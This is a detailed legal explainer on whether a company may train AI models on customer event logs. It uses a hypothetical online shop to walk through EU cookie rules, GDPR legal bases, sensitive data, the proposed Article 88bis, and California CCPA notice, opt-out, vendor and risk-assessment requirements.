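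Audience measurement is the exemption closest to an ordinary event log. Under the Council's text, the measurement must be anonymous and aggregated. The site may do it alone or hire a contractor to do it on the site's behalf, but may not:

- pass the data to third parties;
- combine them with data from elsewhere;
- use them for any other purpose.

France already has a narrower arrangement of this kind, because the CNIL treats some audience measurement as strictly necessary. According to PPC Land's *French data regulator updates cookie exemption rules for websites*, the CNIL recommends that these trackers last no more than 13 months and limits retention of the information they collect to 25 months. It does not accept that a company's economic need makes a tracker strictly necessary.

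### Does Fernhill's log fit the audience exemption?

A user-level log kept for model training appears to fall outside the exemption for two reasons. Fernhill's log contains one row per action and a code for each customer, so it is neither anonymous nor aggregated. Fernhill also wants to use it to predict purchases, which is a different purpose from measuring an audience. The way the log is collected and stored could still qualify, because Fernhill collects it itself and a cloud company that only stores it would count as a contractor.

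Deleting the user codes would not be enough. Suppose Fernhill stored only totals, such as the 2,000 people who viewed both a certain kettle and a descaler. Those totals could be anonymous, and Fernhill could include them in an internal report on its visitors. But using them to recommend descalers to people looking at kettles would still be another purpose. The same limit on purpose would stop Fernhill from collecting user-level events for a report, training on them for a week and then deleting everything but the totals.

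Fernhill might instead argue that recommendations are part of the service its customers asked for. This is more plausible if a customer has switched on personalised recommendations herself and the company reads her device only to provide them. It is harder to argue that training a general model on everybody's behaviour is strictly necessary to provide the page one customer requested, because she could still buy her kettle without the model.

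A fraud model may have a better chance of qualifying for the technical security exemption, because its purpose is at least close to the exempt one and training it on security data could count as processing for the same purpose. But it is unclear whether payment fraud is a matter of "technical" security. BSA, a software industry association, had asked member states to ensure that consent rules did not restrict low-risk work such as preventing and detecting fraud.

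BSA also wanted cookies to be allowed under any of the GDPR's legal bases, but the Council's closed list rules this out. The change would have helped Fernhill far more than the audience exemption, because Fernhill could then have claimed a legitimate interest in recording the events as well as in training on them.

The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) wants to narrow the exemption for audience measurement further by banning persistent identifiers, device fingerprinting and any reuse of the data. Its objection to persistent identifiers is relevant to training because a code that stays the same between visits links separate page views into one person's history.

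The Council's text would also require sites to let users refuse with one click and to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. Under the Council's text, if a customer refused tracking for model training on 1 January, Fernhill could not ask her again until May.

These proposed changes are not close to taking effect. Cornelißen reports that member states would have 24 months after the final law enters into force to put the cookie rules into national law. A developer recording events without consent in 2026 can rely only on the two existing exceptions and any allowance the national authority makes for audience measurement.

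## On what legal basis can a company train on event logs under the GDPR?

A company that trains on personal event logs in the EU can realistically choose among three of the GDPR's six legal bases: consent, contract and legitimate interest. The other three cover legal obligations, threats to someone's life and tasks in the public interest, the last of which might suit a public university but not a shop. AI developers often choose legitimate interest, as Cornelißen notes, although its use for training has been legally contested. It lets a company use the events of everyone who doesn't object, instead of only those who agree, but the company has to show that it needs the data and that its reasons outweigh the effect on the people in the log.

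### Consent

To rely on consent, Fernhill would have to ask each customer whether it may train a purchase model on her activity. The request must name that purpose, and she must be able to refuse and still buy her kettle. She must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, and Fernhill must then leave her events out of further training.

The main drawback of relying on consent is a smaller and less representative log. Suppose that 60,000 of Fernhill's 600,000 European customers are frequent buyers, and that 60% of them agree, compared with 20% of everybody else. Fernhill could then train on 144,000 people, and frequent buyers would make up 25% of them instead of 10%. The model would give too much weight to frequent buyers' habits. If Fernhill could instead train on everyone who didn't opt out, and 2% opted out, it would keep 588,000 people and almost the original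 mix.

Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent, a company that relies on a customer's consent can't switch to another legal basis if she withdraws it or it turns out to be invalid. Fernhill therefore can't use legitimate interest as a backup for consent.

Fernhill needs consent to record scrolling and other events that a script reports from the device, so it makes sense to ask for consent to training at the same time. The choice of legal basis matters most for events the server records without tracking code, such as orders and page requests.

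### Contract

The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Fernhill can process a customer's delivery address on this basis because it needs the address to send a kettle. It might argue that good recommendations are also part of what it offers its customers.

In July 2023, the EU Court of Justice took a strict view of that kind of argument in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with records of their activity on other websites and apps unless the users freely agreed. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to provide the personalised service in its contract. The Court held that this argument works only if the processing is objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to the contract. It doubted that Meta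 needed to personalise content to provide a social network, even though users may find personalisation useful.

The EDPB had reached a similar conclusion about shopping in its 2019 guidelines on the contract basis. One example is an online marketplace that suggests products based on the listings a customer has viewed. The EDPB considers these suggestions unnecessary for running a marketplace, so the marketplace cannot rely on the contract basis for them. Training is even harder to justify as necessary for the contract, because the model mostly benefits later customers. According to Mondaq, a shop also faces a heightened compliance risk if it relies on contract or legitimate interest to make customers open an account for purposes such as personalised recommendations at checkout.

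### Is the interest legitimate?

Two EDPB documents explain how to apply the remaining basis, legitimate interest. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers the Irish regulator's questions about AI models. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final on 10 November, covers legitimate interest generally. In the guidelines, the EDPB warns companies against automatically choosing legitimate interest because it seems less constraining, but also says that this basis is not a last resort.

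Under both documents, a company must meet three conditions: it pursues a legitimate interest, it needs the personal data for that interest, and people's rights do not take precedence over that interest. The company should document its reasoning before it starts.

The first condition is usually the easiest to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real and present, not speculative. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB gives a chatbot that helps users and a system that detects fraud as possible examples. The interest can also be purely commercial, as the Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 in a case about the Dutch tennis association KNLTB, which had sold its members' details to sponsors.

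"Improving our services with AI" would probably be too vague for Fernhill to rely on. "Predicting which products a customer is likely to buy, so that we can show those first on our own site" would be precise enough for a regulator to test. The EDPB expects a company to know at least some context about how it will use a model, even early in development. Keeping a log in case it is useful for some future model would fail this condition.

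### Does Fernhill need the log?

The second condition is met only if the processing helps achieve the purpose and there is no less intrusive way to achieve it. The EDPB adds that if a company could reach the same goal with a model that uses no personal data, it should treat processing personal data as unnecessary. Regulators should also look closely at the amount of data.

Fernhill could test this directly. Suppose it trains three versions of its model and checks how often the product a customer bought is among the model's first ten suggestions:

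| Training data | Personal events used | Correct product in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| A year of European events | 216 million | 31% |
| Three months of European events | 54 million | 30% |
| Anonymous totals of products bought together | None | 24% |

With these invented results, Fernhill would struggle to justify using the other nine months, which add 162 million events but improve the result by only one percentage point. The comparison between 30% and 24% is harder to judge because it depends on how good an alternative has to be. In its final guidelines, the EDPB asks whether a company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less restrictive means. On that wording, Fernhill needs the personal events, because the totals perform clearly worse.

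A footnote in Opinion 28/2024 quotes a stricter standard from the Court's adviser in *Huber*, a 2008 case about a German register of foreign nationals. The adviser thought an alternative only had to perform adequately, even if the original method was more effective. On that view, 24% might be good enough for a shop. The adviser's opinion is not binding, and the EDPB's own wording is more generous to developers. Still, Fernhill would be wise to explain what the difference in performance means for its customers or sales.

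The tennis case raises a different problem. The Court suggested that KNLTB could have left its members in control by asking them before passing on their details. If asking is always a less intrusive alternative, a company that can contact its own customers could rarely rely on legitimate interest. That reading probably goes too far for in-house training. KNLTB disclosed data to outside advertisers, and asking its members would not have made the data less accurate, whereas asking for consent would distort Fernhill's log by changing the mix of customers in it. Fernhill should still record why asking would not work, and this distortion is a better reason than inconvenience.

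The EDPB also expects developers to consider synthetic data as an alternative. Whether it is good enough depends on how well models trained on it perform.

### Weighing Fernhill's interest against its customers'

The third condition is a balancing test, which weighs the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Under Opinion 28/2024, regulators consider what the data reveal, how many people they cover, how much they contain about each person, and the possible consequences for those people. Financial and location data weigh more heavily because they can reveal very private information. Benefits to customers count in the company's favour.

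Customers' reasonable expectations also matter. A customer probably expects a shop to remember her orders and may expect it to suggest a descaler after she buys a kettle. She is less likely to expect it to keep every search for years to train a model. Fernhill can't settle the matter by mentioning the training in its privacy policy, because the EDPB says that doing so doesn't necessarily make people expect it, though leaving it out can make them less likely to.

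In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court accepted that product improvement could in principle be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override the rights of Facebook's users, particularly children, because the processing was extensive, affected users significantly and was not something they could reasonably expect. Some of these reasons are weaker for Fernhill, which sells household goods and records only what happens in its own shop. They become stronger if Fernhill buys data about its customers from other companies or tracks them for years.

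Fernhill can improve its position through the way it designs the project:

| Choice | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ordering products on Fernhill's own pages | Setting individual prices, or selling predictions to advertisers |
| Events | Product views and orders in its own shop | Search phrases, or activity on other companies' sites |
| History | Separate sessions from the last three months | Everything an account has done for years |
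| Customer's choice | An opt-out before training, with no reason required | A form that customers find only after training |

Fernhill can also add safeguards, which the EDPB calls mitigating measures. The EDPB's examples include waiting a reasonable time after collecting the data before training on them, so that people can exercise their rights first. Others are deleting data on request where the law doesn't require it, publishing details of the training data, and stopping anyone from combining data through individual identifiers. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't strengthen Fernhill's case. If three months of events are enough, for example, the second condition already requires Fernhill to discard the rest.

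A model that learns how people replace appliances over several years needs the customer code to link each person's records, though a model that learns from single sessions doesn't. The EDPB accepts that preventing a company from combining a person's data may be inappropriate if the company has shown a reasonable need to combine it. Fernhill would therefore have to show that longer histories improve its predictions enough to justify the additional risk.

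### LinkedIn and the record of failed balancing tests

In October 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing its members' behaviour and targeting advertising at them without a valid legal basis. The case began with a complaint from La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group. LinkedIn had relied on all three of the bases that a shop might consider, and all three failed:

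- its members' consent to the use of data from other companies was not freely given, sufficiently informed, specific or unambiguous;
- its contract with members did not justify behavioural analysis and advertising based on the data it had collected itself;
- its legitimate interest in using its own data for those purposes did not outweigh its members' rights.

The third finding is the most worrying for Fernhill, because it shows that a company can fail the balancing test even with data from its own service. But LinkedIn's purpose was advertising, and a professional network has information about people's careers, so the decision does not mean that all behavioural analysis fails the test.

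LinkedIn's difficulty was fairly typical of the cases that reach a decision. In *Legitimate interest in practice*, McIntyre (2026) describes his report for the EDPB on every published decision about legitimate interest in the GDPR's system for cross-border cases. PPC Land reports that most of the companies in it had trouble with the balancing test. That finding can't be generalized to all companies, because regulators are more likely to write decisions about companies that have attracted complaints.

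McIntyre was surprised at how much the meaning of legitimate interest can differ between member states. Fernhill has no lead authority, so it could face a different interpretation in each country where it has customers.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta's AI training

Meta had more success in a German case that dealt directly with AI training. It planned to start training its AI models on 27 May 2025, using public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop it. On 23 May the court refused, finding after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

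The court saw no equally effective and less intrusive way for Meta to achieve its aim. In the balancing test, it gave weight to the posts being already public and visible to search engines. Users could also object or make their posts private, and Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses from the training data. Because these were urgent proceedings, the ruling does not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

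A shop cannot simply apply this reasoning to its event logs, because customers do not publish their clickstreams. Someone who writes a public post chooses the words and the audience, and can delete it later. Fernhill's customer did not write the record of her 162 seconds on a kettle page, has probably never seen it, and cannot make it private because it was never public.

In other respects, Fernhill has a better case than Meta. Its customers deal with it directly, so it can tell all of them about the training and give them a simple way to opt out. A shopping log is mostly about the shopper, whereas public posts often mention other people, who may not have an account or know that a company is training on information about them. Fernhill's model also has one narrow use, unlike a general chatbot, which can answer questions about almost anything.

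The lack of a direct relationship is most acute for developers who collect public data from other companies' sites. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July, note that private organisations often rely on legitimate interest for scraping, but that the people whose data are scraped are often unaware of it. Whether the data were public is therefore only one factor. The Cologne ruling lends some support to Fernhill's claim that training can be a legitimate interest, but much less to the claim that its customers' rights do not override that interest.

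### Reusing old logs

Fernhill may already have several years of logs that it collected to find faults or process orders. The GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what to consider:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned;
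- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The Court of Justice applied this test to a company's internal use of customer data in *Digi* (C-77/21), decided in October 2022. After a server failure, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied customer data into a database for testing and correcting errors. The Court said this could be compatible with the original purpose of performing customer contracts, because the testing and error correction had a specific link to that purpose. But Digi had kept the copy long after it finished the tests, and the Court held that a company may not keep such a database longer than the tests require.

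Training a purchase model on old orders is less closely linked to delivering those orders than fixing errors is. It still has a reasonable chance of passing the compatibility test if Fernhill uses orders and product views to arrange its own shop. Using fault reports to estimate how much each customer would be willing to pay would be much harder to justify. If Fernhill collected the events by consent, it cannot rely on the compatibility test and has to ask for consent to the new use.

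The GDPR treats further processing for statistics or scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards. Under Recital 162, however, a company must not use the results of statistical processing to support decisions about particular people. Fernhill wants to use its model to decide what each customer sees, so its training fits the statistics exemption poorly, even though a developer might describe a model as a statistical summary of its data. A report on how shoppers in general move between pages would fit better.

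### How much data, and for how long

Even with a valid legal basis, a company must limit how much data it uses. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, October 2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems objected to Meta targeting advertising with data about him from inside and outside Facebook. The Court held that the GDPR's data minimisation principle does not allow a social network to combine and analyse all the personal data it holds to target advertising, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data.

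The ruling concerned advertising, but data minimisation applies to every purpose. Fernhill therefore needs a reason to include each type of event and a limit on how far back the data goes. If mouse movements do not improve the predictions, it should leave them out. It also has to decide how long to keep the training set after training the model. It may need a copy for a while to investigate errors or retrain, but it cannot keep the data just because it might want it later.

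Minimisation doesn't always require the smallest possible dataset. The EDPB accepts that a developer may need some personal data to correct bias or errors, provided it has clearly identified that purpose and other data would not work. If Fernhill's model performs badly for customers who use screen readers, the company might have grounds to keep more of their events, though those events could reveal a disability.

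### Sensitive facts in ordinary purchases

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and a few other matters unless one of ten exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them. For a shop that wants to train a model, explicit consent is usually the only realistic option.

A shopping log can contain such data without having a field for it. An order for a raised toilet seat suggests a disability, and an order for a menorah suggests a religion. The Court of Justice has interpreted the rule broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), also decided in October 2024, it considered Amazon orders for pharmacy-only medicines and held that a customer's order details are health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer might be buying it for somebody else.

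It is less clear how far this extends to household goods. Buying a bath rail reveals less about a person's health than buying a medicine, and merely looking at one reveals less still. If every weak hint counted, almost any detailed log would be sensitive. But in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the company was looking for sensitive facts, and whether or not the information is accurate.

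The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. That could affect a large part of Fernhill's log. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 products reveal something sensitive and each customer looks at 50 products chosen at random. The chance that a customer's history contains at least one of the 100 is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, which amounts to about 237,000 of the 600,000 European customers' histories.

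Fernhill can reduce the problem considerably by removing those 100 products before training. Search phrases are harder to clean because customers can type anything. A filter might catch "toilet seat for disabled" but miss "seat for after hip operation". The simplest solution is to leave search phrases out of the training set unless Fernhill can show that it needs them.

Article 9 has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which helped Meta in Cologne, where the data came from public posts. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that people do not manifestly make data public just by visiting a website, so Fernhill can't use the exception for its private logs of customers' browsing.

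### Notice, objections and impact assessments

Fernhill has to tell customers about the training when it collects their data. The notice must state the purpose, the legal basis, the particular interest Fernhill is pursuing, how long it will keep the data and what rights customers have. If Fernhill later decides to reuse an old log, it must tell customers before it starts.

When a company relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object under Article 21. Ordinarily, a customer must give reasons relating to her particular situation, and Fernhill must then stop using her data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests. A shop would probably struggle to show compelling grounds for keeping one person in a training set of 600,000, so Fernhill might as well let anyone opt out without giving reasons. The EDPB treats such an opt-out, offered before the processing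 starts, as an additional safeguard that can help a company in the balancing test.

The right to object is absolute for direct marketing, including related profiling. If Fernhill used its model to choose products for promotional emails, a customer could stop that use of her data without giving a reason. Fernhill must draw customers' attention to this right clearly and separately from other information, so it can't hide the notice in a long privacy policy.

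Fernhill will probably also need a data protection impact assessment, which is compulsory before processing likely to create a high risk to people. Under guidelines the EDPB has endorsed, a project that meets two of nine criteria will usually need one. Fernhill's project meets two because it evaluates people's behaviour to make predictions about them and does so on a large scale. In the assessment, the company describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, identifies the risks and sets out how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the company has to consult a regulator before going ahead.

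### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle part of this question by proposing a new Article 88c in its Digital Omnibus. The proposed article recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the proposal still required companies to show that they needed the data, pass a balancing test, minimise the data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object.

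Council drafts have treated the provision differently. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft dated 15 April 2026 rejected it. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported that the 21 May draft contained new language saying that AI systems may rely on legitimate interest. The language was in a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not create a rule by itself.

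In June 2026, Denmark said in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI after the removal of Article 88c. In September, a leaked draft by the Irish presidency restored the idea as Article 88bis. The Council included that article in the position it agreed on 21 October, published as ST 14756/2026.

According to Cornelißen, the article would let a company rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. The balancing test would still apply because it is part of that legal basis. The Council would also require safeguards and apply the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

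The right to object is weaker in the Council's version than in the Commission's, because the Council refers to the existing Article 21 instead of an unconditional right. A customer who objected to training would still have to give reasons relating to her situation. But the Council's version would cover more cases. Today the ordinary right to object applies only when a company relies on legitimate interest or a task in the public interest, so a customer whose data a company processes under a contract doesn't have it.

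### The dispute over the new article

Schrems's group noyb sees Article 88bis as an almost unlimited permission. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the Council would automatically presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for people who have never been its customers and for data they entered decades ago. It also argues that the safeguards add nothing because they refer to provisions that already apply, and that the main beneficiaries would be the large American companies that hold the most data.

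If Cornelißen's account of the balancing test is right, noyb overstates the first point, because a company could still lose that test. noyb is mostly right about the safeguards, except for the extension of the right to object. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by a federation of European education unions on the leaked September draft, makes the argument more cautiously. It warns that recognising AI in the law could create a presumption that such processing has significant value to society, which would favour companies in the balancing test. This danger seems more likely, because a court might well give extra weight to an interest that legislators had singled out.

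The EDPB and the EDPS objected instead that the Commission's article added little. Their Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted in February, pointed out that the EDPB had already accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis in Opinion 28/2024. As quoted by PPC Land, they concluded that "it does not appear necessary to insert a specific provision to this effect". If legislators kept the article, the two bodies wanted it to mention the three-part test explicitly.

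Industry groups wanted more than the Council was offering. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), sent in September before the Council reached its position, they complained that the latest draft had not changed course on the issues that matter most for AI development. The people who have to apply the rules inside companies may not agree. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, in which 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first getting consent. The survey was small and covered one industry in one country, so it is weak evidence about European companies in general.

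### What the Council's text would change for Fernhill

Fernhill's purchase model would probably count as an AI system, because the EU's AI Act defines the term broadly enough to include software that learns to make recommendations. Article 88bis would make it easier for Fernhill to show a legitimate interest, but that was already the easiest of the three conditions to meet. Fernhill would still have to justify the amount of data it uses and pass the balancing test.

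The Council's text also contains a narrow exception to Article 9, which could make more difference. According to Cornelißen, it would cover sensitive data only if their presence in the training data was incidental and residual, and a company could not collect them deliberately. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, prevent them from appearing in the model's output or reaching third parties. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the EDPB and the EDPS had welcomed such an exception, subject to conditions. The industry letter welcomed it too.

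For Fernhill, the exception would be most useful for search phrases, because even a careful filter could miss a few sensitive details. Under the existing rules, one missed phrase about a hip operation could in theory bring the whole training set under the ban. The exception would be much less useful for product codes, because Fernhill knows which of its products are mobility aids or religious items and would struggle to argue that it had left those codes in the training data by accident.

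## What does California require before event logs are used for training?

Fernhill's 400,000 Californian customers produce 144 million of the 360 million events it logs each year. California doesn't require Fernhill to have a legal basis for training on those events. But when Fernhill collects them, it must tell customers what it will use them for, and training has to fit what customers would reasonably expect. The rules are much stricter if the log leaves the company. Most of the detail is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the current version of which took effect on 1 January 2026. Breaking the regulations counts as breaking the act.

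### Notice at collection

A business must tell people what personal information it collects, either before or when it collects it. If it gives no notice, it may not collect the information. On a website, a link on each page that collects data is enough, as long as the link leads to the relevant part of the privacy policy and not to the top. The notice must list the categories of personal information, the purposes, how long the business will keep each category, and whether it sells or shares the information.

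For training, the stated purposes matter most. Suppose Fernhill's notice says only that it uses browsing activity to process orders and run its website, without mentioning a purchase model. Under the statute, which Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act* reproduces, a business must give a new notice before using information for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed. A new notice is not always enough, because the new use must also pass the test of customers' expectations.

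Fernhill may also have another company's script on its pages. If that company decides for itself how to use the events, both companies must give notice, but one document can cover both.

### What customers would expect

Section 1798.100(c) of California's Civil Code requires every use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. Section 7002 of the regulations sets out how to judge whether customers would reasonably expect a purpose, or whether it is compatible with the context in which the business collected the information. The business needs consent for any other purpose, and a customer can generally withdraw that consent at any time.

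What customers can be taken to expect depends on:

- their relationship with the business;
- the type and amount of information;
- its source, and how the business collects it;
- how clearly and prominently the business explains the purpose;
- how obvious the involvement of other companies is.

The agency thinks someone buying a product online probably expects the shop to use her information to provide that product. Training a model goes further. But a business's explanations help determine what its customers expect, so Fernhill could change those expectations, for example with a line beside its recommendations saying that it chooses them by learning from what people view and buy. The EDPB is more sceptical that telling people about a use makes them expect it.

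Fernhill has a stronger argument that training is a compatible purpose. Compatibility depends largely on how closely the new use is linked to what customers expected when the business collected their information. The agency considers the link strong when a business uses information to fix errors in a service the customer requested, and weak when a cloud-storage company uses customers' information to develop an unrelated facial-recognition service. The argument for compatibility is also stronger if the new use is on the statute's list of business purposes, which includes internal research for technological development and improving a service the business controls.

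A model that arranges Fernhill's own shop fits that list and is closer to fixing errors than to developing facial recognition. A general shopping agent that Fernhill planned to sell to other retailers would be much harder to defend. But none of the examples in section 7002 involves a shop training on its own log, so a regulator could disagree with either conclusion.

Even for an acceptable purpose, Fernhill has to consider the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to customers, and safeguards such as encryption or automatic deletion. If three months of events work almost as well as a year's, as in the earlier comparison, Fernhill would struggle to justify using the other nine months in California too. But if its training passes this test, Californians don't have the general right to object that Europeans have when a company relies on legitimate interest.

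### Opting out of sale and sharing

A business sells personal information if it makes the information available to a third party for money or "other valuable consideration". If Fernhill gave its log to an AI developer in exchange for free access to the developer's model, that would probably be a sale. Customers can opt out of such a sale and of sharing for advertising.

They can do this automatically by using a browser that sends every site they visit a signal not to sell or share their information. A business that sells or shares information must apply the signal to the browser or device and to any associated profile, including one identified only by a code. If the customer is logged in, the business must also apply it to her account. From 1 January 2027, another California law, AB 566, will require browsers to offer such a signal, so businesses will probably receive more of them.

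Suppose Fernhill sells a coded copy of its Californian log to a developer of shopping agents in March, and 10% of its Californian customers have already opted out. It must first remove those 40,000 people, who produce about 14.4 million events a year, from the copy. If another customer opts out in April, Fernhill must stop selling her information as soon as feasible and within 15 business days. It must also notify anyone who bought her information from it after she made the request. Her opt-out does not affect the March copy, so the developer could still train on her events. She would need to make a separate request to have them deleted.

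Fernhill can't rely on its European cookie banner to handle these opt-outs, because the agency considers cookie choices to be about collection, not sale. After a customer opts out, Fernhill must generally wait 12 months before asking her to opt back in.

### Sensitive information

The CCPA treats some personal information as sensitive, including information that reveals someone's religious beliefs, ethnic origin or precise location, and information a business collects and analyses about someone's health or sex life. The revised regulations add the personal information of anyone the business knows to be under 16.

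In Europe, if a log includes an order for a raised toilet seat or a menorah, Fernhill could need explicit consent to train on it. In California, Fernhill can use such orders unless the customer tells it to limit their use, and this right has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply if Fernhill uses the information only to provide the goods a customer reasonably expects, to resist fraud, or to improve a service it controls, provided the use is necessary and proportionate. It also doesn't apply if Fernhill isn't trying to infer characteristics about people. The agency's example is a website that uses what visitors type about a health condition only to return search results.

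A purchase model that learns which products people buy together probably falls within these exceptions. If Fernhill trained a model to label customers as disabled and then targeted them with mobility aids, it would be inferring a characteristic, and customers would have a much stronger claim to limit that use. An ordinary purchase model may also learn a pattern that corresponds to disability without anyone labeling it, but Fernhill could probably still rely on the exception for inferences because it depends on the purpose of the processing.

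### When a vendor may train on a client's log

Fernhill might hire a vendor that supplies recommendation software to many shops. With the right contract, the vendor is a service provider, and giving it the log is not a sale. The vendor may then use the log for the specific purposes in the contract.

Section 7050 also lets the vendor use the log internally to build or improve the services it provides to Fernhill, even if the contract doesn't list this purpose. A shop that objects to this training should therefore expressly prohibit it in the contract. The main restriction is that the vendor must not use the personal information to perform services for anyone else.

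The agency gives the example of an email marketing company. The company may study how one client's customers respond to its emails and use the results to improve the service it offers everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send emails for another client. By analogy, a recommendation vendor could learn from Fernhill's log that people who view kettles often buy descalers, and use that pattern in its product for all shops, but it could not keep a profile of each Fernhill customer and use it to recognise her elsewhere.

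If a model has memorised individual customers' histories, using it for another shop might amount to using those customers' personal information on that shop's behalf. The email example doesn't settle the question.

The contract must also forbid the vendor from combining Fernhill's data with personal information from other sources, unless the rules expressly permit it. Linking the same shopper's records across several clients is therefore risky, even if that would produce a better model.

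| Vendor's plan | Likely position under the CCPA |
|---|---|
| Train a recommender for Fernhill alone | Allowed under a proper contract |
| Learn general patterns that improve the recommender for every client | Probably allowed |
| Recognise Fernhill's customers in other shops | Not allowed |
| Train an unrelated product, and give Fernhill a discount in return | Probably a sale |

In the last case, the vendor is no longer just serving Fernhill, and the discount is probably valuable consideration. Fernhill would have to let people opt out, including through browser signals, and sign a different contract limiting what the vendor may do with the data.

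The vendor also isn't a service provider if its contract is missing or doesn't meet the regulations, and the transfer may then count as a sale or sharing. The contract must describe the purpose specifically, and a reference to the whole agreement isn't enough. It must also give Fernhill the right to check how the vendor uses the data. If Fernhill never uses that right, it may not be able to argue later that it had no reason to suspect misuse.

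### When training requires a risk assessment

Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to carry out a risk assessment before starting any of six activities, which Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) also describes. They are:

- selling or sharing personal information;
- processing sensitive personal information;
- using automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for a significant decision about a consumer;
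- using systematic observation to draw automated inferences about workers, students or applicants;
- drawing automated inferences about people from their presence in a sensitive place, such as a clinic or a place of worship;
- processing personal information to train certain technologies.

Training requires an assessment only if the business intends to use the data to train one of two kinds of technology. One is ADMT for significant decisions. The other includes tools that recognise faces or emotions, verify identity, or identify or profile people by their physical or biological characteristics.

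Automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) is technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisionmaking, or substantially replaces it by leaving no human involved. To count as human involvement, an employee must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Just clicking "approve" is not enough. A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare, which excludes advertising.

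Fernhill doesn't need an assessment to train its purchase model, because deciding whether to show someone a kettle isn't a significant decision. This holds even though the model may be ADMT, since it chooses products without a person reviewing each choice. Fernhill would need an assessment before training a model to decide, with no human involved, who may pay for a kettle over six months, because lending services include instalment plans. It would also need one if it planned to let another company use the model that way.

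| Fernhill's project | Is an assessment necessary? |
|---|---|
| Train the purchase model on its own ordinary events | No |
| Train a model to approve instalment plans automatically | Yes |
| Train a fraud model to verify that a shopper is the account holder | Yes |
| Sell the log to an AI developer | Yes, because of the sale |
| Train on orders that reveal a customer's religion | Probably, because the data are sensitive |

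The last row is debatable. Under the statute, sensitive information processed without the purpose of inferring characteristics counts as ordinary personal information for the act's other sections, so Fernhill could argue that it needs no assessment. But the agency gives the example of a toy shop that collects children's birthdays to send them coupons. It concludes that the shop needs an assessment because the data are sensitive, even though the shop isn't trying to infer anything about the children. Fernhill would avoid the dispute by removing revealing products before training, as it would probably have to in Europe anyway.

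### What the assessment contains, and when it is due

A business must weigh the privacy risks of the processing against its benefits. The goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. The business must state a specific purpose, so "to improve our services" is not acceptable. It must also record the minimum data it needs, roughly how many people the data cover, how long it will keep the data and what safeguards it plans. The agency's examples of safeguards include differential privacy and federated learning.

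The written report may not show how the business reached that judgment. To simplify the rules for businesses, the agency removed the duty to document the benefits and negative impacts, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. A business still has to identify both, but a regulator who asks for the report could receive a full description of the data and safeguards without the comparison that is supposed to decide whether the project goes ahead.

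The main deadlines, which Alston & Bird (2026) also set out, depend on when the processing began:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New processing since 1 January 2026 | Assessment before the processing starts |
| Processing that began earlier and continues | Assessment by 31 December 2027 |
| Assessments carried out in 2026 and 2027 | Information to the agency by 1 April 2028 |
| Assessments carried out from 2028 | Information to the agency by 1 April of the following year |

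If Fernhill has been selling its log since 2024, it has until the end of 2027 to assess the sales. If it starts selling the log now, it must complete the assessment before the first sale. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change that increases the risk.

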